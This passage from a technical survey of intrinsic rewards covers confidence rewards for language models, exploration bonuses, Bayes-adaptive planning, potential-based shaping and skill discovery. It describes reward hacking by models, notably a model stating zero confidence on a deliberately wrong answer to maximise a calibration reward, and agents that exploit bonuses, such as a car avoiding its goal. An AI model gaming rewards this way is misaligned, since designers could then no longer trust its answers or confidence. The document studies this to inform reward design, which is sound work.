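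Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise and fall to a shift from too little confidence to too much. In one example, an untrained model found the remainder of a polynomial correctly but kept rechecking its answer until it reached the length limit. After 80 steps of training, a model answered the same problem quickly, but it added up the coefficients wrongly and did not check the sum. Words such as "wait" and "but", which often introduce a check, became rarer during training.

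The decline did not happen in every case. A small model with extensive mathematical training improved from 53.2% to 67.0% with self-certainty as the reward. Qwen3-4B, rewarded for low entropy at each token, started at 59.1% and was still at 78.8% after 80 steps. Zhao and colleagues report that Intuitor stayed near its peak for two passes through the training problems, or about 117 steps.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found the same rise and fall across a wider range of intrinsic rewards. The timing depended mainly on the model's abilities and preferences before training, and much less on technical choices. The paper's explanation is that these rewards sharpen the model's existing preferences without adding knowledge.

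Suppose a model chooses between two answers to each of ten problems. It is right 60% of the time on eight of them and 40% of the time on the other two, for an average of 56%. If training makes it always give its more common answer, the average rises to 80%. But if it starts out right 60% of the time on only two problems and 40% of the time on the other eight, the same training lowers the average from 44% to 20%. Confidence goes up in both cases, so the reward can't distinguish them.

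This explanation treats each problem separately, but collapse also depends on the number of training problems. He and colleagues found that training on small sets of problems avoided collapse, even when the model's preferred answers were all wrong at first. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes collapse to a change in the model's parameters that many problems reinforce at once. Removing this shared component prevented collapse, and restoring it caused collapse again, which is good evidence for the paper's explanation. However, the paper's forecasts were no more accurate than predicting collapse every time.

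In these experiments, the confidence reward replaced the designer's reward in training. Performance on the designer's objective improved while greater confidence led to finished, well-presented answers, then fell once the model became confident in its mistakes. A designer can keep the gain by stopping training when performance peaks, but finding that peak normally requires a set of problems with known answers. The designer's objective then still guides training, because it determines when to stop.

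### Combining intrinsic rewards with correct answers

Zhao and colleagues also trained with both rewards. Giving them equal weight throughout training produced 63.2% on MATH500, slightly less than the 63.6% from rewarding correct answers alone. Training first for self-certainty and then for correct answers produced 67.2%, compared with 64.4% after the same amount of training for correct answers only. The difference is 14 problems out of 500, so the experiment needs repeating, but it suggests that self-certainty is more useful as preparation than as a permanent part of the reward.

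A reward for accurate confidence can also conflict with correctness when the designer wants both. Suppose a model has to state its confidence c, between 0 and 1, and earns 1 − (c − y)², where y is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If it tries a problem it would get right 40% of the time, it does best to state 0.4, which earns 0.76 on average. But it can earn 1 by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. An extra reward of 0.5 for correct answers doesn't prevent this, since an honest attempt then earns only 0.96 on average. An extra reward of 1 prevents it on any problem the model has some chance of getting right.

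Tan, Lin and Motani call this confidence reward hacking in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026). They show how to construct rewards that rule it out, and report that models exploit flawed rewards on some problems in practical datasets.

Curiosity rewards instead favour answers the model finds unlikely. The standard versions are hard to use with language models. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) explains that counting does not suit the large set of possible answers, while the intrinsic curiosity module and random network distillation need additional networks. Several newer methods therefore use the model's own probabilities. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) adds a curiosity reward to a reward for consistent reasoning, because the model's answers can become too alike to compare. Neither reward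 depends on whether an answer is correct, so the curiosity reward supports another auxiliary reward.

*CDE* (2025) keeps the designer's reward and adds a bonus for answers with high perplexity, meaning that the model gave their words a low probability. An unlimited bonus could encourage unlikely but poor answers, so the method caps it at |r|/κ, where r is the original reward and κ is a number the designer chooses. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, a wrong answer can never earn a bonus, so the bonus affects only which right answers the model prefers. But a model that gets a problem wrong every time then receives no bonus for trying something new, even though exploration would be most useful there. If wrong answers earn −1 instead, they can receive a bonus of up to 1/κ. With κ = 2, a wrong answer earns at most −0.5, so the model has a reason to explore and every right answer still earns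 more than every wrong one.

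## Can rewards for curiosity and exploration be derived from the task itself?

A designer who adds an exploration bonus has to guess how much exploration the task needs. In principle, an agent can work this out by maximising only the designer's objective and planning for what it will learn along the way. It then explores whenever it expects the information to gain more reward than exploring gives up. The Bayes-adaptive decision process, which goes back to 1959 work by Richard Bellman and Robert Kalaba, describes such an agent.

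### Learning as part of the plan

The designer starts with a prior, which gives the probability of each environment the agent might be in. After every step, the agent uses Bayes' rule to update these probabilities. The process has four parts:

- Its state is a pair (s, h), where s is the agent's present situation and h is everything it has observed and done so far.
- Its actions are the ordinary ones.
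- Its reward is the designer's reward, averaged over the environments that are still possible.
- Its transition probabilities are averages of the same kind, and each step adds the latest action, reward and state to h.

A policy in this process chooses an action for every possible history. It specifies how the agent behaves at first and how its behaviour changes with experience, so it is a complete learning algorithm. Q-learning is one such policy. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest average return over the prior, including what the agent gains and loses while learning.

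Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, give the example of a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. Eating the weed earns 21 per step. A bush stands nearby, and moving between the two plants costs 5. There is a 10% chance that the bush provides food worth 150 per step, and otherwise it provides nothing. The caterpillar can find out only by eating there. With a discount factor of 0.95, the two sensible plans have these values:

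| Plan | Bush has food (10%) | Bush is empty (90%) | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the weed | 420 | 420 | 420 |
| Try the bush, and return if it is empty | 2,845 | 351 | 600 |

A wasted trip loses 69 and a successful one gains 2,425, so the caterpillar should go. This calculation includes no reward for curiosity. By the same calculation, the caterpillar should stay on the weed if the chance of food is below about 3%.

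Whether exploring is worthwhile also depends on the discount factor. At 0.8, staying is worth 105 and trying the bush only about 100.5, so the Bayes-optimal caterpillar never tries it, even if the bush is full of food. An agent can therefore be Bayes-optimal without ever finding the best policy for its actual environment.

### Why agents still need bonuses

Exact planning of this kind is rarely possible. Even on the ring of four squares, an agent with two actions has more than a million possible histories after 20 steps. In *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2012) point out that for many priors the set of possible beliefs is infinite, and that an agent that keeps learning may never return to an earlier belief.

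A common shortcut is to average the possible environments into one and plan as if beliefs would never change. In the averaged environment, the bush always gives 15 per step. Moving there for good is worth 280, less than the 420 from staying on the weed, so the caterpillar never leaves. Lidayan and colleagues argue that Q-learning and policy-gradient methods have a similar fault, because they estimate a policy's return as if the agent would never revise it.

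The fault is clear if the caterpillar is already at the bush. The shortcut assumes that it will take one bite and go back to the weed whatever it finds, which gives the bite a value of 389. (The paper prints 369, but its terms add up to 389.) In fact the caterpillar would stay if it found food, so the bite is worth 637.

A bonus can make up for this. If the planner adds about 7.4 to the reward for each meal at the untested bush, going there looks better than staying. The designer no longer needs the full Bayes-adaptive calculation, but has to find a bonus of the right size that disappears at the right time.

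### From visit counts to information gain

The simplest bonuses of this kind depend on n, the number of times the agent has taken an action in a state. Alexander Strehl and Michael Littman's method adds a bonus of β/√n and limits how far the agent can fall short of the best policy in the actual environment. In 2009, Zico Kolter and Andrew Ng used β/n and showed that their agent approximates Bayes-optimal behaviour when the prior treats each state-action pair separately and the agent knows the rewards.

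Kolter and Ng also proved that no bonus as small as β/n can guarantee near-optimal behaviour in the actual environment. The error in an average of n observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, more slowly than 1/n. After 100 tries, 1/√n is 0.1 and 1/n is 0.01. If a good action gives poor results at first by chance, a bonus of β/n may therefore be too small to make the agent try it again. Their two results are compatible because a Bayes-optimal agent may also stop trying the best action, as the impatient caterpillar does.

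Counts are of little use in large environments, where the agent rarely sees exactly the same state twice. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replace them with pseudo-counts, which they derive from a density model, a model that assigns a probability to each state. Let ρ be the probability it gives to a state, and ρ′ the probability it gives after seeing that state once more. The pseudo-count is

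N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If a state has made up 3 of 10 observations, a model that only records frequencies gives ρ = 3/10 and ρ′ = 4/11, and the formula returns 3, the true count. A model that generalises across similar images can also give a new image a pseudo-count above 0 because it resembles earlier ones.

Pseudo-counts connect visit counts with curiosity. A common curiosity reward is information gain, which measures how far an observation shifts the agent's beliefs. Bellemare and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of density models,

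information gain ≤ log ρ′ − log ρ ≤ 1/N̂

In the example, the middle quantity is about 0.19 and 1/N̂ is 0.33. A bonus of 1/√N̂ is 0.58, which is larger than either, so it encourages at least as much exploration as information gain does. Combined with Kolter and Ng's proof, the inequality means that a bonus proportional to information gain is too small to guarantee near-optimal behaviour.

The researchers tested a pseudo-count bonus on five Atari games in which random exploration works badly. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where most published agents scored close to zero, their agent learned within 50 million frames to pass through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms. One run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames.

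Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, study how information gain affects regret, the return an agent loses compared with one that knows the environment from the start. If the weight on information gain stays fixed, an agent that always takes the action with the highest total of reward and weighted information gain can abandon the best action for good, and its expected regret then grows in proportion to the number of episodes. If the agent instead uses the square root of the information gain, suitably scaled, regret grows only with the square root of the number of steps, as long as the agent's way of grouping states loses no relevant information.

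Even the corrected bonus has a weaker guarantee than methods that measure uncertainty about the value of actions. Kandemir and Çelikok conclude that seeking information brings no advantage when the reward is fixed. It has an advantage over those methods when someone chooses new rewards after seeing the agent's data, because knowledge of the environment helps with any reward. These are mathematical guarantees, not measured scores, but they give a reason to base the bonus on uncertainty about value for one known task and on general information for tasks still to be chosen.

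### A bonus that uses the prior

Visit counts ignore what the agent already knows. If two corridors are certain to be identical, exploring one tells the agent about the other, but the second corridor's count stays at 0. Sorg and colleagues therefore base their bonus on the spread of the agent's beliefs:

bonus = β_R·σ_R + β_P·√(Σσ_P²)

Here σ_R is the standard deviation of the expected reward across the environments that are still possible, and each σ_P is the standard deviation of the probability of one next state across those environments. Both shrink as the agent becomes sure of how the environment works, even if the environment itself is random. The agent stops getting a bonus for watching a flickering television once it knows how often each picture appears, although it can never predict the next one.

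For the caterpillar, the bush gives either 150 or 0, so σ_R is 45 before the first bite. With a weight β_R above about 0.16, the bonus reaches the 7.4 needed to send the caterpillar to the bush. One bite reveals which reward the bush gives, so σ_R falls to 0 and the bonus disappears. A count-based bonus of 1/√N would still be 71% of its original size for a second bite.

The right weight depends on the task, though. With a discount factor of 0.8 and any weight above about 0.28, the caterpillar makes a trip that a Bayes-optimal caterpillar would not make.

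Sorg and colleagues prove that a version of this agent behaves nearly optimally, with high probability, on all but a limited number of steps. The limit grows only polynomially with the amount of experience needed to learn each action's effects. The proof has two parts:

1. By Chebyshev's inequality, a quantity rarely lies many standard deviations from its mean. A large enough bonus therefore covers the errors in the agent's averaged model, so the agent almost never underestimates what it could earn.
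2. If the agent's plan uses only actions it knows well, its estimate is accurate as well as optimistic, so the plan must be close to the best. If the plan is likely to reach an unfamiliar action, the agent soon learns something. This can happen only a limited number of times.

The amount of experience needed depends on the prior. If the agent knows that every action has one fixed result, a single try is enough. With a standard uninformative prior, the bonus shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of tries. This essentially reproduces Strehl and Littman's method.

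The weights in the proof are far larger than the ones that work best. For the caterpillar's two states and two actions, a guarantee that holds with 90% probability requires a β_R of about 36, more than 200 times the value that gets the caterpillar to the bush.

The variance-based bonus performed best in a version of the game *Hunt the Wumpus*. The agent has one arrow with which to kill a monster hidden in a 4 × 4 cave with pits. It notices a smell next to the monster and a breeze next to a pit, so each observation changes the probabilities elsewhere. Over 500 games, the agent with the variance-based bonus earned an average of 0.508 per game, compared with about 0.29 for either type of count-based bonus and 0.27 for the same planner without a bonus. All the agents had the correct prior, and the researchers tuned each bonus separately. When the count-based bonus had a large weight, the agent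 mostly turned in circles, which was safe but gave it no information. The variance-based agent sometimes kept looking for pits after it had located the monster, when it no longer needed that information.

Newer methods keep the basic idea. *EUBRL* (2025) uses the agent's uncertainty to direct exploration while reducing the influence of unreliable reward estimates, and proves that its regret is close to the lowest possible. An ordinary bonus cannot draw an agent to an action for the first time, because the agent receives the bonus only after trying the action. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore raises the estimated value of untried actions directly.

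### What information is worth

Lidayan and colleagues use the Bayes-adaptive process to explain why existing auxiliary rewards help or fail. They split the value of being in situation s with history h into two parts:

V(s, h) = [V(s, h) − V(s, h₀)] + V(s, h₀)

V is the return a Bayes-optimal agent can expect, and h₀ is the history before it has learned anything. The part in brackets is the value of information, which is how much the agent's experience has changed the return it can expect from s. The last term is the value of opportunity, which is the return an agent with no experience could expect from s. The value of opportunity is high near a known goal and low near an icy cliff.

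They then classify auxiliary rewards by the part of this value each one estimates:

| | No signal about opportunity | Warns of poor opportunities | Points to good opportunities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards information | Prediction error, visit counts, information gain, entropy bonuses, distinguishable skills | Empowerment (the agent's influence over what happens next) | Variance-based bonuses, first completion of a subtask |
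| Does not reward information | None listed | Surprise avoidance, penalties for overextending a robot's joints | Closeness to a goal, reaching a subgoal |

Unlike earlier classifications, this one includes what each reward must track to be useful. Prediction error is useful when surprising observations give the agent information that raises its return. It is not useful with the noisy television, because knowing which picture appeared does not help the agent earn reward, so that information has a value of 0. A count-based bonus would fail in the same way with a television that had endless new channels. Surprise avoidance works where unpredictable situations tend to be dangerous.

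However, the definition combines how useful information is with whether it is good news. Before the trip, the caterpillar on the weed can expect 600. If it finds the bush empty and returns, it can expect 420, so by this definition the information is worth −180. Yet the information is useful because it stops the caterpillar from making the trip again. A designer who wants to reward finding things out regardless of the answer has to reward the amount of information, as most curiosity bonuses do, which brings back the problem of rewarding useless information.

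The definition also assumes that the agent makes the best use of what it learns. The forager that could not remember which corridors it had checked would get little from the same observations.

### Potentials over histories

A bonus that reflects the value of information can still bias the final policy if it persists after the agent has learned what it needs, as *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* warns. Lidayan and colleagues therefore extend potential-based shaping from states to whole histories:

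F = γΦ(h′) − Φ(h)

Here h′ is the history after the latest step. The potential Φ can be any measure of the agent's situation and knowledge. On the ring, it could be the number of different squares the agent has visited. With γ = 0.9, the agent's first step to a new square earns 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, while standing still earns −0.1. Once the agent has seen all four squares, every action earns −0.4, so the shaping reward no longer favours any of them.

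Their first theorem states that adding F never changes which learning algorithms are Bayes-optimal, and that no other form of auxiliary reward has this property in every Bayes-adaptive process. As in the original shaping theorem, the intermediate potentials cancel. If the potential is bounded, only −Φ(h₀) remains, which is the same for every algorithm. To prove the converse, they construct an environment in which any other reward reverses a choice between two actions. The auxiliary rewards must be kept out of the history, because the agent could otherwise mistake them for evidence about its environment.

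Bahrpeyma classifies a fixed potential over beliefs as ordinary static shaping on a larger set of states, because the rule never changes. This helps explain why the result holds, although Lidayan and colleagues note that the proof needs extra care because rewards become part of the state.

The theorem applies most directly to meta-learning, in which an outer algorithm searches for a good learning algorithm. For a planner that looks only k steps ahead, the paper proves that the loss from using the shaped reward is at most

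2γᵏ[Φ_max + R_max·γ/(1 − γ)]

where Φ_max and R_max are the largest sizes of the potential and the designer's reward. For the potential on the ring, this is 26 × 0.9ᵏ. At k = 50 the limit is 0.13, but at k = 20 it is 3.2, more than any policy on the ring can earn, so it guarantees nothing to a short-sighted planner.

Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for a policy over states, and a potential that keeps changing can lead it to the wrong policy. The second theorem adds the conditions that the potential never decreases over time and has an upper limit. Then, for any small number ε, there is a time after which every policy that maximises the shaped return is within ε of the best by the designer's objective.

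The proof follows from the two conditions. A quantity that only rises and has an upper bound must level off, so eventually less than ε of its rise remains. In an episode of N steps, the shaping rewards add up to γᴺ times the final potential, minus the starting potential. All policies share the starting potential, and once the quantity has levelled off, the final potential can give the chosen policy an advantage of less than ε. Episodes must have equal length, or the agent must receive the remaining shaping rewards at once when an episode ends early.

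The theorem does not bound how long this takes. Suppose a television can show 10,000 different pictures. A count of the different pictures the agent has seen meets both conditions, so the agent might spend a long time watching before the guarantee takes effect.

### Three experiments

Lidayan and colleagues compared ordinary bonuses with potentials over histories in three settings.

The first was a meta-learning task with two slot-machine arms, one that paid out 10% of the time and one that paid out 90%. An outer algorithm trained a neural network to choose well over a life of ten pulls, without knowing which arm was which. Early in training, the network switched arms too often, so the researchers encouraged it to stay with the first arm that had paid out. When they rewarded the number of pulls of that arm directly, the network learned to keep pulling it even when it was the bad arm, which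 is the first to pay in about 10% of cases if an agent pulls at random. When they used the same number as a potential, training reached low regret sooner than without shaping and still arrived at the best strategy.

In the second experiment, an agent had 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward, of 10 per pull. The researchers tried a bonus equal to ten times the entropy of the last ten pulls. Ten pulls of different levers have an entropy of 2.3, so the bonus could reach 23 per step, more than twice the reward for the right lever. The agent found the right lever but kept leaving it to pull others. When the researchers instead used the number of different levers tried as a potential, the agent tried more levers than one with no auxiliary reward and then settled on the right one.

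The third was *Mountain Car*, in which a car in a valley must first climb the slope opposite its goal to build up momentum. The designer's reward is −1 per step, and an episode ends after 200 steps or when the car reaches the goal. The researchers compared three auxiliary rewards:

| Auxiliary reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Distance from the bottom of the valley | Climbed further early on, then avoided the goal to keep collecting the bonus |
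| The same distance as an ordinary potential | Did not avoid the goal, but learned no faster |
| Furthest distance so far, smoothed, as a potential over histories | Reached the goal sooner and kept doing so |

The researchers multiplied the first bonus by 4, so any distance above 0.25 earned more than the designer's penalty of 1. They acknowledge that a different weight might have prevented the hacking. The ordinary potential may have failed because the car has to roll back to build momentum, and each time it did, it lost the bonus it had gained. The record of its furthest distance never falls, so rolling back brings no extra penalty.

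### What the designer still has to supply

Deriving exploration from the task requires a prior over environments as well as an objective. If the caterpillar assumes a 10% chance of food but the true figure is 1%, the trip lowers its expected return from 420 to about 375. If it assumes there is no chance, it never discovers its mistake. For a game with a known set of levels, a designer may be able to sample environments instead of writing down a prior. For a robot that will work in unfamiliar homes, the designer has to guess the prior, and how well the robot explores depends on how accurate that guess is.

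Designers also have to convert each bonus by hand. To convert a curiosity reward, Lidayan and colleagues split it into two potentials. One was a fixed model's error in each state, which stood for the state's novelty. The other was a learned model's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of transitions. In a corridor of eight states with a noisy television near the start and a reward at the far end, the original curiosity reward kept the agent at the television. The converted version and each potential on its own helped the agent reach the far end sooner.

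However, the researchers wrote the fixed model themselves and gave it an error of 0 in the first state, 1 in the next three and 3 in the last four. This potential therefore rises towards the reward, which may explain some of the improvement. The accuracy potential does not directly indicate where the reward is, but the researchers also chose which transitions it would cover.

The automatic conversion in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* means the designer does not have to build a potential by hand. Lidayan and colleagues object that it cancels every bonus at the end of the episode, although what the agent has learned remains useful in the next one. The designer therefore has to choose between the automatic method and a hand-built potential that represents lasting knowledge.

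The experiments give little guidance on how this choice works in large environments. The most complex, *Mountain Car*, has only two state variables, position and velocity, and the researchers could easily find a quantity that rises steadily as the car learns. A game with images on the screen offers many possible measures of progress, and the designer would have to guess which to use as the potential.

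## What objective do rewards for learning skills serve?

Designers often use skill rewards before any task exists. A simulated robot might spend ten million steps learning to run, turn and jump before a designer gives it the task of reaching a flag. During practice, the designer has no task reward to combine with the skill reward, so they can't choose a weight β, impose a constraint or check that the best policy stays the same. This makes skill rewards harder to relate to the designer's objective than curiosity or exploration bonuses, which usually accompany a task.

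### Options and subgoals

The standard mathematical description of a skill is an option, which consists of a policy and a rule for when to stop following it. An agent can choose an option as it would a single action, and then follows the option's policy until the option ends. This reduces the number of decisions between an early choice and a later reward. On the ring of four squares, the Q-learning entry for stepping forward from the first square stayed at 0 until the fourth lap. If the agent also has an option that walks until a lap is complete, choosing it from the first square earns a discounted reward of 0.729. With a step size of 0.1, the option's entry therefore rises to 0.073 on the first lap.

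In 2004, Andrew Barto, Satinder Singh and Nuttapong Chentanez used intrinsic rewards to build a collection of options. The designer marked some events as salient, such as a light coming on. When the agent first caused one of these events, it created an option for causing it again and trained that option with a subgoal reward. The agent also received a bonus that was large while it predicted the event badly and shrank as its predictions improved, so it practised each skill for a while and then moved on. Barto describes these skills as building blocks that save the agent from solving each new problem with its most basic actions.

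Options reduce the risk that an agent will stay at a subgoal to keep collecting the bonus, because the subgoal reward trains only the option's policy. If the task reward alone trains the policy that chooses between options, the agent has no incentive to stay, and the designer doesn't need a weight β. But someone still has to choose the subgoals, and Lintunen and Machado (2026) object in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* that a designer who supplies them assumes what the agent should discover.

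### Rewarding progress

An agent can instead practise many goals and earn a reward for improving at them. For a goal g, the learning progress is

r(g) = recent success rate on g − earlier success rate on g

If the agent succeeds in 2 of its first 10 attempts at a goal and 6 of the next 10, it receives a reward of 0.4, the change in its success rate. It receives no reward for goals that it has mastered or that are impossible.

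Without discounting, these rewards add up to the final success rate minus the initial one, so learning progress is a potential-based reward over histories, with the success rate as the potential. Suppose practice raises the success rate from 0.2 to 0.9 on one goal and from 0.1 to 0.3 on another, for a total progress of 0.9. If a later task is equally likely to be either goal, the agent's expected success rises from 0.15 to 0.6. This increase of 0.45 is the total progress divided by the number of goals, so maximising progress prepares the agent for tasks drawn evenly from the goals it practises. If some goals are more likely than others to become tasks, the designer should give progress on them more weight.

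Success rates are noisy, though. If an agent always succeeds half of the time, the measured change between two blocks of ten attempts has a standard deviation of about 0.22. Increases and decreases cancel out on average, but if the designer rewards changes in either direction, to encourage the agent to return to skills it is forgetting, the agent earns an average of about 0.18 per comparison without learning anything.

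### Empowerment

Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures how much influence an agent has over its future observations. It is the capacity of a communication channel whose input is the agent's actions and whose output is the state that follows:

empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

Here A is an action or a sequence of actions, S′ is the resulting state, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions from state s. On the ring, the two actions lead to different squares, so one-step empowerment is 1 bit. In three steps the agent can reach any of the four squares, so three-step empowerment is 2 bits.

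A flickering television adds nothing to the agent's empowerment, because the agent's actions don't affect the picture. A remote control with 16 buttons, each for a different channel, raises one-step empowerment on the first square to at least 4 bits. An agent that seeks empowerment would then stay by the television, even though changing channels doesn't complete any laps.

Empowerment also steers agents away from traps. If the agent could never leave the fourth square, its empowerment there would be 0. Avoiding traps makes sense when the later task could be anything, because it keeps more tasks possible, but it is unhelpful if the designer wants a robot to enter a charging dock that holds it in place.

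### Skills an observer can tell apart

A related approach treats the skill itself as the input to the channel, so the agent earns more when its skill label z is easier to work out from where it goes. Karol Gregor, Danilo Rezende and Daan Wierstra introduced this idea in 2016 as variational intrinsic control. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, developed it into DIAYN, the skill method in the MiniGrid comparison. It maximises

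I(S; Z) + H(A | S) − I(A; Z | S) = H(Z) − H(Z | S) + H(A | S, Z)

S is the state, Z the skill label and A the action. H(Z) is constant because the agent draws labels with equal probability. A low H(Z | S) means that the state reveals the skill, and a high H(A | S, Z) means that each skill acts as randomly as it can while remaining recognisable. The learning algorithm handles this last term. The other two give the skill reward

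r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of drawing the label and q(z | s) is a trained network's estimate of that probability once it has seen the state.

Suppose an agent has two equally likely skills and can end on the left or the right. Skill 1 ends on the left 90% of the time, and skill 2 ends on the right 90% of the time. Before seeing the end state, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about which skill the agent used. Afterwards the uncertainty is 0.469 bits, so the mutual information between skill and end state is 0.531 bits. The average reward is the same. The agent receives log₂ 0.9 − log₂ 0.5, or 0.848, when it reaches the skill's usual side, and log₂ 0.1 − log₂ 0.5, or −2.322, when it reaches the other. Weighted by 0.9 and 0.1, these average 0.531. The average would be 1 bit if each skill always reached its own side, and 0 if both skills always ended on the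 left.

Variational intrinsic control uses only the final state and also learns how often to draw each skill's label. Eysenbach and colleagues found that, on a simulated running robot, the method soon drew only a handful of skills. The more diverse skills were drawn more often, so they got more practice. DIAYN keeps the label probabilities equal to prevent this.

Neither method takes distance into account. The mutual information in the example is the same whether left and right are one step apart or a thousand. *COLLIE* (2026) points out that maximising mutual information does not encourage exploration and may produce static behaviour, since an agent can make its skills recognisable by holding a slightly different pose for each.

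### A distribution of later tasks

The separation of the agent's goals from the designer's suggests an answer. While the agent practises, it maximises the skill reward. The designer judges the practice by how well the agent does later:

J = expected return on a task T, after practice and n steps of adaptation to T

where T comes from a distribution over the tasks the agent may face. Barto's emphasis on competence points to the same test, and it fits the optimal reward problem, whose objective can average over environments and ignore the early part of a lifetime.

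Suppose a hall leads to four rooms, and the later task will be to fetch something from one of them. The probabilities are 50% for room A, 30% for B, 15% for C and 5% for D. An agent with reliable skills for reaching A and B can do 80% of the tasks immediately, while an agent with equally reliable skills for C and D can do 20%. The skill reward is the same for both agents because each pair of skills has a mutual information of 1 bit, even though J differs between them.

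The value of n also affects how much the skills help. With n = 0, the agent needs the right skill in advance. If n is very large, an agent that never practised may learn the task just as well. The designer must also decide whether to count the practice steps. Eysenbach and colleagues found that starting from DIAYN's best skill sped up learning on three simulated robots, but they left the practice steps out of the comparison. They assumed either that these steps didn't matter or that many later tasks would benefit from the same practice.

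### What mutual information guarantees

Designers may have no idea which tasks an agent will face. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this case by assuming the worst possible reward. They describe each policy by ρ(s), the share of its discounted time that it spends in each state. If the reward depends only on the state, ρ determines the policy's return. The mutual information between skills and states is the average KL divergence between each skill's ρ and the average ρ of all the skills. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ.

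On the ring, with almost no discounting, an agent that settles on one square spends nearly all its time there, while one that keeps walking spends a quarter of its time on each square. Four skills that each settle on a different square have a mutual information of 2 bits. Adding walking as a fifth, equally likely skill lowers this to 1.6 bits, because walking has the same ρ as the average and so contributes 0. The set of skills that maximises mutual information therefore contains no skill that completes laps.

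Eysenbach and colleagues prove two general results about the skills themselves:

- Every skill is an optimal policy for some reward that depends on the state.
- The skills do not, in general, include an optimal policy for every such reward. Unless several policies happen to be equally far from the average, there are at most as many different skills as states.

With ten states and four actions, this means the agent can learn at most 10 skills, but up to 4¹⁰ (about a million) policies may each be needed for some reward. Adding more labels would not help, because the extra ones would duplicate existing skills. An agent that tries its skills on a new task and keeps the best may therefore fall well short of the optimum.

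The reward for laps depends on the step from the fourth square to the first, not on the state alone. The paper handles such rewards by adding the previous action to the state. Walking then differs from any mixture of standing still, so it becomes a fifth skill, and the mutual information rises to log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Whether the agent learns the skill the designer will want therefore depends on what the designer includes in the state.

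The main theorem concerns the average of the skills:

min over ρ, max over r of [regret + KL(ρ* ‖ ρ)] = max I(S; Z)

Here ρ is the agent's starting distribution over states, r is the reward that an adversary chooses, and ρ* is the distribution the agent adopts in response. Regret is how much less reward ρ* earns than the best policy. The agent chooses ρ* to minimise the sum of regret and a KL divergence penalty for changing from ρ to ρ*. By the theorem, the best ρ is the average of the state distributions of the skills that maximise mutual information.

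The proof has two steps. First, the worst reward makes the agent move to the policy furthest from its starting point, and the total cost is then the KL divergence between them. Second, the starting point that minimises this worst-case divergence is the average that maximises mutual information, which is a known result in information theory. On the ring, this means spending a quarter of the time on each square. The total cost of moving from there to any single square is 2 bits, and from any other starting point it would be higher for at least one square.

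This is a guarantee about the worst case, so it may be a poor guide to J. Suppose that 97% of later tasks strongly reward being on the first square and 1% reward being on each of the other three. The even starting point has a penalty of about 2 bits on every task. A starting point with time shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% has a penalty of 6.6 bits on the rare tasks but only 0.04 bits on the common one, for an average of 0.24 bits.

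The theorem also assumes a finite set of states, policies not limited by the size of a neural network, and an agent that can adjust its state distribution directly and exactly. Real agents adjust a network's weights and have to find out which states the new policy visits. Eysenbach and colleagues accept that their model of adaptation is unrealistic, but they regard the result as the first formal link between mutual-information skills and later tasks. The result does give these skill rewards a precise designer's objective, though it does not guarantee that one of the skills will solve a later task.

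### Results on later tasks

Newer methods reward the agent for travelling. METRA, which Seohong Park, Oleh Rybkin and Sergey Levine published in 2024, learns a map φ that gives each state a position, with consecutive states at most 1 apart. Each skill is a direction z, and the reward is

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

Over an episode, the rewards add up to the distance the agent has travelled in direction z. The agent can therefore earn at most 1 by moving between states one step apart, and up to 1,000 by moving between states 1,000 steps apart.

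METRA's designers presented it as an alternative to mutual information. *Can a MISL Fly?* (Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues, 2024) argues that METRA maximises mutual information plus an exploration bonus. The paper's simpler version, contrastive successor features (CSF), performed about as well as METRA on most tasks. A simulated ant trained without the exploration bonus, on mutual information alone, failed to discover skills. This supports the complaint that making skills distinguishable is not enough.

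These skills can still fail when conditions change. Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*, trained skills without a task, froze them, and then trained a controller to choose among them to reach a goal. The table shows average success rates for CSF, METRA and their own method, GenDa:

| Robot and task | CSF | METRA | GenDa |
|---|---|---|---|
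| Humanoid, fixed start | 35% | 52% | 83% |
| Humanoid, random start | 8% | 4% | 68% |
| Humanoid, hard maze | 1% | 0% | 41% |
| Quadruped, fixed start | 50% | 81% | 78% |
| Quadruped, random start | 1% | 4% | 35% |

During practice the robots had always started from the same place, and their policies had come to depend on their coordinates. A skill that made a robot walk north near the starting point could make it do something else elsewhere. GenDa discourages the policy from using location and relabels old experience as the meaning of each skill changes. The researchers devised these tasks themselves and ran only four random seeds, but METRA's drop from 52% to 4% is too large to be due to chance alone.

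GenDa's designers acknowledge that rewarding distance encourages large movements, which hinders the small, precise ones needed to handle objects. The reward thus favours later tasks that involve getting from place to place, even though nobody specified a task during practice.

Other researchers train an agent on skills and the task together, which makes the skill rewards much easier to judge. Lintunen and Machado built an agent called Wayfarer that learns slowly changing features of its observations, such as which part of the game world it is in. Each skill is rewarded for raising or lowering one of these features. A separate network learns from the game score alone when to use the skills and when to act directly.

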